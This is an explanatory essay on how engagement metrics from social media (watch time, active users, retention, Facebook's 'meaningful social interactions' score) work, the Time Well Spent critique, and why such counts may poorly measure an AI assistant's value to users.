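# Engagement metrics from social media as measures of an AI assistant's value

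## Engagement metrics and how they became the measure of success

Engagement metrics measure how people use a digital product, including what they click, how many minutes they stay, and how often they return. In the 2010s, social media and video companies built their products around these metrics. Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT now judge their products partly by the same metrics.

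A company would usually like to know how much good its product does. Benefit is how much better off a person is for having used a product, either in that person's own considered judgment or by a measured outcome such as a passed exam. Server logs don't record benefit, so companies use engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to observe. It is far from obvious that engagement is a good proxy for an assistant's benefit, since a person who gets the right answer quickly has a reason to close the window.

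### What the numbers record

Session length is how long someone uses a product in one sitting, measured in minutes or, for a chatbot, in conversational turns. Time on platform is the total across sessions over a day or a week. Both metrics measure how much attention people give a product, but not what they get from it. A forty-minute session with an assistant could mean that it helped someone solve a hard problem or that it repeatedly misunderstood an easy one.

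Daily, weekly and monthly active users count the different people who use a product at least once in the period. These counts don't measure how long anyone stayed, and the choice of period can change how products compare. Suppose the same 100 people use one product every week for four weeks, while a second product attracts 100 new people each week and loses them all. Both have 100 weekly users, but the first has 100 monthly users and the second has 400. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect*, a commentary on how OpenAI reports ChatGPT's audience (800 million weekly users as of October 2025), suggests that the company prefers the weekly count because many users drift in and out. This is an outsider's guess about motive, though the arithmetic behind it is sound.

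Retention, or the return rate, is the share of users who come back within a set period. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of 18 people from platforms and research institutions, treats retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform. It reserves "engagement" for actions on a single item, such as a click or a comment, though the term commonly covers minutes and visits too. Retention is closer to a judgment of the product than a click is, but it doesn't distinguish people who come back because the last answer worked from those who come back because it didn't.

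Companies use two tools to make decisions from these counts. One is the A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. The test is only as good as the metric it compares, and it misses harm or disappointment that takes longer to build up than the test lasts. Cunningham and colleagues say that tests before a launch usually last one to two weeks, while comparisons used to judge a team's work last six to twelve months.

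The other tool is the ranking model, the system that orders posts or videos by predicted user responses. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe the usual sequence. A platform removes items that break its rules, picks a manageable set of candidates from a pool that can run to billions, scores each candidate for the particular user, and then reshuffles a little for variety. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum,

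$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x),$$

where each $p_i(x)$ is the estimated probability that this user will click, like, share or otherwise respond to item $x$, and $w_i$ is the weight the company attaches to that response. The company's idea of value sits in the weights. A response that leaves no trace, such as regret the next morning, has no term in the sum unless somebody goes out and asks about it.

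### Ana and Ben

Engagement counts can be a poor measure of how much people benefit from an assistant, as two invented users show. Ana asks one question a week, gets a good answer in three minutes and leaves. Ben chats for an hour every day to put off a decision he knows he has to make.

| In one week | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average session length | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time on platform | 3 minutes | 420 minutes |
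| Days on which the user counts as active | 1 | 7 |
| Weekly active users | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the following week | yes | yes |

Ana and Ben count equally toward weekly active users and weekly retention, but Ben spends 140 times as long on the platform. Ana doesn't score higher than Ben on any metric in the table, although she is the one the product has clearly helped.

If the company tests a better version, it might answer Ana in one minute and help Ben so well that he makes his decision on the third day and stops using the assistant. Their combined time would fall from 423 minutes to 181. Weekly active users would stay at two for that week and might drop to one the week after, because Ben would no longer have a decision to avoid. A team that launches whatever raises either number would reject this version. In contrast, a change that lengthened Ben's daily hour by a tenth would add 42 minutes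 a week, as much as fourteen more people like Ana.

The example works because it specifies what Ben is doing. Someone reading a real log wouldn't know that, and another user might spend the same daily hour practicing Portuguese.

### Why companies settled on them

Engagement counts cost almost nothing to collect because the servers already log the activity. They are available within days and, unlike surveys, they cover every user. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms show survey questions for only a small fraction of users and items, then train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at their workshop reported that such predictions typically correlate only weakly with real answers, at about 0.2.

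Financial incentives also favor engagement metrics. When advertisers pay for a product, the company sells more advertisements as more people spend more time on it. Moehring and colleagues add that the extra activity provides data for targeting those advertisements. Companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward companies for large audiences.

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that leaders at social platforms care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. They give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. He also observes that most publicly traded platforms report just one non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users. Short-term engagement is therefore a proxy for retention, which is itself at best a proxy for benefit to users.

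### YouTube's move from views to minutes

YouTube has already changed its proxy for success once, and it explained the change publicly. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the team prioritized video views, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Machine learning optimized for clicks increased views sharply, but it also led viewers to hop from one video to the next, often because the recommended video wasn't the one they wanted.

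In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor watch time, the minutes people spend watching, and later that year it began adjusting search results in the same way. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explained that ranking by views had rewarded videos that people clicked and then abandoned, and joked about the revealing thumbnails that resulted. The new system favored videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. When viewers watch longer, the post reasoned, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found." It added that more watching meant more revenue for creators.

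This seems to have worked as a fix for the click count. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. The post offers no separate evidence that longer viewing meant happier viewers.

The engineering followed. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system in two stages, one neural network to pick candidates and another to rank them. The ranking network estimated how long a user would watch each video if the site displayed it. Its method was weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of an event, here a click: the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. YouTube trained on past recommendations, gave each clicked video a weight equal to its watch time, and gave each unclicked one a weight of 1. *Deconfounding Duration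 Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out what happens to the odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{E[T]}{1-P} \approx E[T].$$

Here $N$ is the number of recommendations shown, $k$ the number clicked, $T_i$ the watch time of the $i$-th clicked video, and $P = k/N$ the click rate. $E[T]$ is the average watch time per recommendation, with unclicked recommendations counted as zero. When clicks are rare (around 1 percent on YouTube, according to the 2022 paper), $1-P$ is nearly 1, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time. To score a new video, the system exponentiates the network's output, which is the logarithm of the odds.

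Ranking videos by expected watch time instead of clicks penalized misleading thumbnails. Suppose 4 percent of people who see a video's lurid, misleading thumbnail click it and leave after 30 seconds, while 2 percent of people who see another video's accurate thumbnail click it and watch for five minutes. The first video's click rate is twice as high, but its expected watch time is only 1.2 seconds per person who sees the thumbnail, compared with 6 seconds for the second.

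The approximation fails when clicks are common. In a simulation, the tutorial *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* set the click rate at one in a thousand and recovered the true average almost exactly. With a click rate of one half, the estimate was 12.6, but the true value was 6.3. The method has a more basic problem with feeds that play full-screen videos automatically. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that without a click to start the video, the method lacks the labels it needs. Researchers have moved on to other estimators, but they still use them to estimate watch time.

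*Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) distinguishes two errors in using watch time to judge what people like, which would remain even if watch time were estimated perfectly. Long videos collect more minutes than short ones at the same level of interest, and people spend some time on videos that don't interest them before they give up. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had added other signals, including viewer surveys.

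### The same chain of reasoning in 2026

In July 2026, engineers at Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images called pins, published a more careful version of YouTube's inference in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to train ranking models for retention, but doing so directly is hard because return visits are rare, come late, and depend only slightly on any one recommendation. They therefore looked for behavior within a session that predicts whether a user will return.

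The researchers took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and asked which of them would be active on three or more days in each of the next two. About 4 percent were. How people used the site predicted this increase better than how much of it they saw. Clicking pins and touching many topics lightly looked like good signs when measured by raw volume, but became bad signs when the team compared each person's actions per pin displayed with that person's own recent habit. Saving pins and following one pin to related ones were good signs under either method.

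The team then extended the finding by examining session length and return times. On the home feed, someone who had just opened and saved a pin was expected to view the feed 7.8 more times before leaving, compared with 4.45 times for someone who had only arrived there. At all nine cut-offs between 2 and 38 minutes, people whose sessions ran longer than the cut-off returned sooner than people whose sessions were shorter. At the 20-minute cut-off, the typical difference was about 2.7 hours. The team inferred that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster revisits, and faster revisits to retention.

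Wang and colleagues call the evidence on session length observational, which is an important caveat because somebody planning a wedding will save more pins, stay longer and return sooner, whatever the ranking model does. The tiny p-values rule out chance as the explanation for the gap, but not differences in what users were already planning.

The A/B tests are stronger evidence. Rewarding recommendations that led to later downloads and screenshots raised time spent by 0.10 percent, what Pinterest calls successful sessions by 0.36 percent, and weekly active users by about 0.1 percent. The ranking change caused these gains, but the tests randomized the ranking, not session length, so they don't show that longer sessions brought people back. In one trial, a penalty on pins that users opened for under a second improved the home feed's overall figures, but over a longer measurement, engagement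 and retention trended down among less regular users. The team had to set a separate threshold for them.

The Pinterest paper refers to long-term user value throughout, but the outcomes it measures are all recorded behavior. A session counts as successful if the user saves, opens, downloads or even just searches for something, whether or not the user finds what they were looking for.

### Goodhart's law and the case for engagement

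Goodhart's law is the standard warning about such substitutions. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had targeted monetary figures that moved with inflation and the relationship had broken down. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes Marilyn Strathern's popular 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In one of the paper's examples, English hospitals were given a target for emergency waiting times, and some kept patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures put the share of patients seen within four hours at 90 percent, but a survey of patients put it at 69 percent.

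They give YouTube's watch time as another example. They cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who says the metric favored conspiracy videos because viewers who distrust all other media keep watching YouTube. The mechanism is plausible, but Chaslot's account doesn't establish how large the effect was.

Under Goodhart's law, minutes of use can become a worse measure of an assistant's value once a team tries to increase them. Before that, long use and real help may well go together across most users. Once the team's bonus depends on minutes, it looks for the easiest way to add them, which may be to keep users talking without helping them more. The damage can be slight or severe, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) ties it to how extreme the gap between measure and goal can become.

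There is a reasonable case for measuring success by engagement. People usually abandon useless products. They know things about their own needs that survey designers don't, and a company that overrides their choices in the name of quality can be accused of paternalism. This case assumes that what people choose shows what they want, or what is good for them, which economists call revealed preference. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stated this assumption when he testified in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, report that he called it a "basic assumption" that people will use a valuable thing more because it is useful to them. He also said that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had since moved away from them.

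Some evidence supports him, particularly over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group, so viewers evidently watched less over time when shown more of these videos. Moehring and colleagues accordingly class long-term retention as a clear signal of what users value, and clicks and watch time as ambiguous ones.

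The plaintiff's lawyer asked Zuckerberg whether people also tend to use a thing more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," he answered, adding that he didn't think it applied. (Meta and YouTube are both appealing the jury's verdict, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).) If value leads to use, then a product that nobody uses is probably worthless, and low engagement is a good sign of that. But inferring high value from heavy use also requires assuming that little else, such as addiction, produces heavy use. Ben, for example, returns every day and would count as retained as long as he remains undecided.

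## The Time Well Spent critique, 2013–2018

Tristan Harris, a designer at Google, told PBS that his colleagues would debate whether a phone should buzz for every new email, but that there was no bigger conversation about when email makes people's lives better. So he made a slide deck for Google's staff, *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* (Harris, 2013), in which he argued that people often use technology against their better judgment, partly because of how products are designed. The deck grew into a campaign, Time Well Spent, to change what technology companies count as success.

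### Harris's argument

The deck lists five human weaknesses. People forecast badly. A notification about a tagged photo seems to offer a quick look but will probably lead to 20 minutes on Facebook. They find intermittent variable rewards, which arrive unpredictably, especially hard to give up. Refreshing an inbox or scrolling an endless feed is like pulling the lever of a slot machine. They hate to lose out, so they keep checking in case there is an important message among the trivial ones. They choose differently when they pause than when they react, and effortless scrolling removes the pause. Finally, they give in to urges more easily under stress, and Harris thought email itself causes stress.

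He proposed a remedy for each. Products could help people predict how long something will take, collect notifications into digests, and make temptations a little harder to give in to. Google already did this with unhealthy snacks, which it kept in jars slightly out of sight.

In 2016 Harris published an essay with a longer list. Drieling reproduces its ten headings, which include social approval and the urge to return a favor. Another covers endless feeds and autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. B&T's *Ex-Googler Attacks Tech World For Hijacking People’s Minds* recounts the experiment Harris used to explain both, in which people eating from secretly refilling bowls consumed 73 percent more calories than people with ordinary bowls but felt no more satisfied.

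These weaknesses are old, and Harris argues that companies exploit them because of competition. His 2017 TED talk, *How a Handful of Tech Companies Control Billions of Minds Every Day*, gives a simplified example. YouTube autoplays the next video and gets more of people's time. Netflix sees its share shrinking and autoplays the next episode, so Facebook autoplays the videos in its feed. A company that refused would lose users' time to the others.

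Social media can keep people up at night without anyone at these companies wanting it to. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, remarked that he knew plenty of well-meaning people there, Harris agreed that the problem was the competition for attention. A team that runs A/B tests on minutes of use and keeps the winning versions will end up with whatever holds attention, even if nobody on the team knows the psychology behind it. Harris thought that Facebook's feed favored outrage for this reason, without anyone having consciously chosen it.

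In 2013 Harris hoped that his employer, Google, could break the pattern. He wrote that its main business was answering searches and "getting people on with their lives," and that it set the notification standards for more than half of the world's mobile phones. His description was generous, since Google's YouTube had started ranking videos by watch time the year before, and one of his own examples was a viewer who follows related YouTube videos until two in the morning.

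### Hours together minus hours online

Harris's favorite example of a better measure came from Couchsurfing, a website that matches travelers with people who will host them for free. RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman* credits the measure to Edelman, a programmer who later worked with Harris. Edelman also claims to have invented the metrics that drove Couchsurfing.

In *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, Harris explains the calculation, which he dates to 2007. Couchsurfing estimated the hours a guest and host spent together from the number of days, then asked both how good the experience had been. It subtracted the time people had spent on the website from the positive hours and called the result "net orchestrated conviviality." In *Aligning Technology with Humanity*, Lieberman reports from an interview with Max Stossel, another campaigner, that guests and hosts gave their ratings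 on a numerical scale.

Neither account explains how a rating became a number of positive hours. One simple way to do it would be

$$\text{net good hours} = \sum_s h_s\,(g_s + k_s) - \sum_u t_u,$$

where $h_s$ is the estimated time together during stay $s$, $g_s$ and $k_s$ are the guest's and host's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and $t_u$ is the time that member $u$ spent on the website.

Suppose a guest and host spend 10 hours together and their ratings come to 0.8 and 0.6, so the stay produced 8 good hours for the guest and 6 for the host. The guest spent three hours online arranging it and the host spent one, which leaves a net of 10 hours. Now suppose Couchsurfing is considering two changes. One is a faster search, and the other is an absorbing feed of members' profiles that leads to no extra stays.

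| Version of the site | Good hours together | Hours on the website | Net good hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Faster search | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Feed of profiles | 14 | 7 | 7 |

A team with a target for time on site would choose the feed and reject the faster search, but ranking the three versions by net good hours reverses the order. Similarly, a traveler who searches for five hours without finding a host adds five hours to time on site but subtracts five from net good hours.

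Harris explains the subtraction by calling time on the website "a cost to people's lives." Members browse profiles to meet someone, and they can't spend those hours on anything else.

This reasoning suits Couchsurfing unusually well because the benefit comes after the user leaves the site. Someone who reads, studies or works through a problem on a screen benefits during the session, so subtracting all of that time would be a mistake. Harris seems to have recognized this. For an imagined social network about cooking, he would count the articles people were glad they had read, and subtract only the ones they weren't glad about and the scrolling they disliked. For a professional network, he suggested counting welcome job offers and subtracting time on the site, which would require deciding how many hours a job offer is worth.

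The formula also doesn't subtract the good hours travelers would have had without Couchsurfing, although Harris described the result as good hours that would never have existed otherwise. A traveler with no host might still have had a fine evening at a hostel.

### What the evidence supported

The campaigners made three claims that are easy to confuse: people regret some of their use, product design causes some of that regretted use, and companies could measure something better.

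Harris and Edelman argued about regret mostly from experiences they expected their audience to share. Harris described clicking on photo notifications while knowing that each would take up 20 minutes. In an open letter of January 2018, *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)*, Edelman wrote that many people wake up feeling that their late-night scrolling was a waste of time, but he cited no survey. Facebook's researchers lent some support in December 2017, when, according to Nieman Lab, they acknowledged that too much passive scrolling can be detrimental. Feeling worse isn't quite the same as regret, though, and none of this evidence shows what share of people's time was involved.

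The case that design drives use rested largely on the word of designers. Fortune (2017) described a group of them, including Justin Rosenstein and Leah Pearlman, who had worked on Facebook's "like" button, and who pointed to tricks such as the red of Facebook's notifications. They had inside knowledge of the products, although some had also become campaigners. Snapstreaks are a more telling example. Snapchat displays the number of consecutive days on which two people have exchanged messages, and according to Harris, teenagers going on vacation give friends their passwords to keep the count alive, or send pictures of walls and ceilings to meet the day's quota. He named no source for this. If his account is true, it is good evidence that design drives use, because hardly anyone would send a friend a picture of a ceiling if there were no count to maintain.

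However, people who use a product more don't necessarily regret the extra time. Autoplay also saves a click for someone who wants the next episode. A company could have separated these effects by turning autoplay off for a random group of users and later asking both groups how they felt about their time, but the campaigners had no such experiment to cite. Researchers ran experiments on self-control and regret in the following years.

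Couchsurfing showed that a company could build a better measure, but not that a company selling advertisements could stop measuring success in minutes of use and survive. Harris's own account of the race for attention is a reason to doubt that one could. He hoped that labels would help, as they had for organic food, and that app stores would display certified products more prominently.

### Objections

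The obvious objection to the critique is that it is paternalistic, since people are free to leave Facebook. Fortune (2016) replied that people can't easily leave a messaging service that all their friends use. Anderson asked Harris what was wrong with content that had simply become very interesting. Harris answered that even a perfect recommendation would only be better at keeping someone at the screen, because the system has no information about the viewer's other limits, such as the need for sleep. The two then agreed that a company could ask people whether to serve the preferences they hold on reflection or the ones behind an instinctive click.

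That is a good answer when a company does ask its users. Couchsurfing used its members' own ratings, and Stossel insisted that "no one decides what's best for you but you." Harris's deck is more open to the charge, because he wrote that such change "can only happen top-down" and compared Google to a doctor whom patients trust. But a company that leaves autoplay on by default also makes a choice for its users.

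Even people sympathetic to the campaign found its central phrase vague. Digital Mindfulness complained that the media and Facebook's executives used it freely, though it was unclear what it meant in daily life. One response is to ask users whether their time was well spent, but this works better for some products than for others. Two people who have just spent a weekend together can say whether they enjoyed it, but someone who spent an evening scrolling may have seen a friend's good news, an hour of nothing much and a quarrel, and might judge the evening differently the next morning.

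Other critics thought the evidence of harm was thin. BusinessLIVE's *Your brand on Facebook* (2018) noted that people disputed whether social media causes unhappiness or merely accompanies it, and that some researchers linked only bad experiences online to depression. CJR's *In 2019, will the tide turn against Facebook and social media* cites the journalist Anya Kamenetz, who saw the fight against screen time as close to a "moral panic" like earlier ones over comic books and video games. The campaign's core complaint holds despite this objection, since an hour that someone regrets spending is a loss even if it doesn't make them ill. But Harris went much further in the TED talk, calling the race for attention the problem "underneath all other problems," including those of democracy, and he didn't have nearly enough evidence for that claim.

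A last objection is that the campaign taught people to manage their phones when it should have targeted the companies' revenue. Harris did give such advice. In a Vox video described in kottke.org's *posts about Tristan Harris*, he recommended turning off notifications that don't come from humans and setting the screen to grayscale. But he addressed his deck to the people who build products, and by 2017 he was openly questioning advertising. In *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, Harris (2017) told a Stanford audience to judge a company's goals by what it is beholden to, whatever its stated mission.

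Edelman partly disagreed. He thought a well-intentioned team without advertisers would still struggle, because software constrains behavior more tightly than laws or customs do. A teenager can defy a dress code, but Twitter users can interact only in the ways its code allows. If a platform displays a count of likes, someone who would rather not depend on other people's opinions has to resist the product's design.

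### Facebook, Apple and Google take up the phrase

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg adopted the campaign's slogan. CMSWire quotes his announcement that a major focus for the year was "making sure the time we all spend on Facebook is time well spent." At the end of the month he reported that changes to the site had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day. Facebook had more than a billion daily users, so the cut came to less than three minutes a day for each of them. Fortune had put average daily use of Facebook and Messenger at 50 minutes. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says he wants us to spend less time on Facebook* (2018) reported that much of the technology press took his talk of quality over quantity as spin on bad numbers. BusinessLIVE suggested another motive, protection against future lawsuits.

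Newton's *‘Time well spent’ is shaping up to be tech’s next big debate* covered the dispute over the phrase. In a passage quoted in Digital Leadership Associates' *Is Facebook as addictive as tabacco*, Newton explained that Zuckerberg used it to mean that independent research shows people value their time on Facebook and feel better afterward. Harris wanted companies to stop measuring comments and shares and look at what they contribute to people's lives. Facebook's ranking change, the same month the article appeared, still counted comments and shares.

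Edelman's letter was friendlier. He wrote that he had coined the phrase "time well spent" in a conversation with Harris in 2013, and that he believed Zuckerberg was serious. But he warned that the work would change Facebook more than the move to mobile phones had. Its teams would have to learn what users value in their relationships and redesign everything around it, without imposing the company's own values.

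Apple and Google brought the idea to phones the same year with Screen Time and Digital Wellbeing, which show people how long they spend in each app and let them set limits. Digital Wellbeing came with Android 9 in August. Stossel had suggested something similar in his interview with Lieberman, and Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* credits the movement with getting such features into both operating systems.

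The tools showed users how many minutes they spent, which companies already knew, but not whether that time was worthwhile. To stop, users still had to rely on the self-control that Harris had described as overmatched. In March 2018, according to Fortune (2018), he had instead wanted Apple to design phones that interrupt people less by default, so that the settings would "work for everybody."

By then Time Well Spent had become the Center for Humane Technology, with a longer list of concerns that included polarization and shrinking attention spans. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, Harris argued for changing companies' incentives, through governments if possible. Edelman continued to work on measurement. According to his Alignment Forum profile, *Joe Edelman*, his surveys led directly to changes in how Facebook ranked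 its feed and how Apple ranked its App Store.

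## Facebook's meaningful-interactions change, 2017–2021

Facebook had two reasons for changing how it ranked posts in January 2018, but it publicized only one, its users' well-being. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that the News Feed, the site's main scrolling list of posts, would favor posts likely to start conversations among friends and family and show fewer videos and other posts from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg called this the start of a series of design changes, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, he cited research that linked connecting with people on social media to happiness and health, and said that passively watching videos or reading articles might not have the same effects. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a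 result of the changes.

The other reason was that people were responding less to what they saw. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, made public in 2021. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Facebook feared that users would eventually leave. Its teams never worked out why the numbers had fallen, though they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

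A company can sincerely hold both of these motives if talking to friends is good for people and also brings them back. But some conversations bring people back without doing them any good, so a company that wants only the good ones needs a way to distinguish them.

### How the score worked

Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, a team had little over a month at the end of 2017 to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. The team based the weights partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and partly on experiments that gave some people's posts a few more likes or comments. It used the experiments' results to predict how many more original posts people would write.

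For the first half of 2018, Metz reports these values:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values for likes, reactions, reshares and comments but different values for event replies. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A photo or video could also make a message or reshare significant.

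Facebook then adjusted for how well the people involved knew each other. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. In symbols,

$$\text{MSI} = \sum_j w_j\, c_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for interaction $j$ and $c_j$ is the multiplier for closeness, taken here to be 1 for friends.

Suppose Carla posts a photo of her garden, and her friends like it and scroll past. Dan posts a complaint about a new bike lane, and people argue about it.

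| Response | Carla's photo | Dan's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from friends | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Emoji reactions from friends | 10 × 5 = 50 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Significant comments between friends | 0 | 12 × 30 = 360 |
| Significant comments between strangers | 0 | 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108 |
| **Total** | **150** | **508** |

Dan's post scores more than three times as high as Carla's photo, even though her photo pleased 110 people and four people could have written all 24 comments on his post. The multipliers narrow the gap a little, but Dan would still have 256 points if strangers had written every comment. The length rule doesn't favor kind comments either. "You have no idea what you're talking about" is long enough to count as significant, while "So happy for you" is one word too short.

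These totals count what has already happened. To order a feed, Facebook had to predict how each viewer would respond, and it used the kind of weighted sum that ranking models generally use. Say a friend of both Carla and Dan has a 20 percent chance of liking the photo and a 2 percent chance of writing a long comment on the complaint. The photo gets 0.2 points from the predicted like, and the complaint gets 0.6 from the predicted comment. Dan's post ranks higher even though the friend is ten times less likely to respond to it in this way. (This is a simplification. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, note that by Facebook's own account its software could take more than 10,000 signals into account.)

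MSI was meant to reward interactions between friends, so posts by newspapers and politicians needed another way to earn a high score. According to a leaked explanation quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), Facebook predicted whether a viewer would reshare a public post and how much the viewer's friends would then react, comment and reshare. It called this predicted activity downstream MSI. If a viewer had a 1 percent chance of resharing an article, and the reshare would draw 200 points' worth of responses, the article got 2 points. Publishers therefore had a strong incentive to produce articles that readers would reshare and their friends would argue about.

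The weights also did not account for differences in what people meant by the same action. According to Merrill and Oremus, Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged users to click the angry reaction to show that they disliked something, although doing so made Facebook show similar posts more often. An employee wrote in a note quoted by Metz that people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but it had the same weight as any other reaction.

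### The fall of 50 million hours

At the end of January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that time spent on Facebook had fallen by 50 million hours a day. Facebook (2018) attributed the drop to changes made in the previous quarter, including showing fewer viral videos. On the earnings call, Zuckerberg said that new video recommendations and other quality changes had cut time on the site by about 5 percent in the last three months of 2017. Facebook didn't launch the MSI ranking until January, so MSI didn't cause the drop.

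BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* correctly placed the drop in time spent before the new ranking. Fortune (2018) reported the drop together with Zuckerberg's hopes for meaningful interactions, so readers could easily attribute the lost hours to the ranking change. Zuckerberg had encouraged that connection, and the video cut behind the drop did share the aim of reducing passive watching. But the figure doesn't measure the effect of the MSI formula.

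Facebook's executives also didn't expect the lost time to cost much money. The finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that passive video earned less for the time people spent on it. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that people who interact with friends and family view more posts, which creates more chances to show ads. Wehner did say the quality changes had contributed to a fall of 700,000 in daily users in the United States and Canada from the previous quarter.

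### What MSI did to engagement

MSI largely did what Facebook's managers needed. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. According to an internal note from November 2019, cited by Metz, MSI raised interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the News Feed. Both reports about time may be right, because the News Feed is only part of Facebook, but the tests may also have used different comparisons.

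The gains weren't universal. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India, and by the end of September it was mixing MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer effectively increased sessions. Facebook had introduced the measure as an alternative to maximizing time spent, but the team was still judging it partly by how often people opened the app.

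Users got some of what Mosseri had promised. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz describe, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. A formula with multipliers for closeness should produce this improvement. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the harm from giving comments and reshares extra weight exceeded the benefit of seeing more from close friends.

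### Outrage, publishers and political parties

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The researcher found that links to BuzzFeed, a publisher known for viral lists and quizzes, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. This is only a correlation, since a shocking story can attract both clicks and hostile comments under any ranking formula. But publishers can copy the kind of story that does well without knowing why it does, and the researcher predicted that some would do this to the detriment of their audiences.

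Facebook's internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. Social Media Today cites another internal finding, that people were four times more likely to encounter misinformation in a share of a share than in a typical photo or link. A formula that rewarded long chains of reshares would therefore tend to favor such material, even if nobody at Facebook wanted to spread it.

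BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the change in the fall of 2018. One of his company's successes that year was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," a post that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its articles about self-care and animals did poorly. "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions," he wrote, adding that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

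Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018. Breitbart, a provocative right-wing site, lost 46 percent of its traffic over the same period, while ABC News lost 12 percent. That would be surprising if the new ranking simply rewarded anger, as the simplest version of his complaint holds. It is more likely that Facebook cut the reach of publishers in general and gave some of it back to individual posts that people argued over.

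Political parties described similar effects to Facebook's researchers. According to an internal report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the new ranking. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They claimed that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

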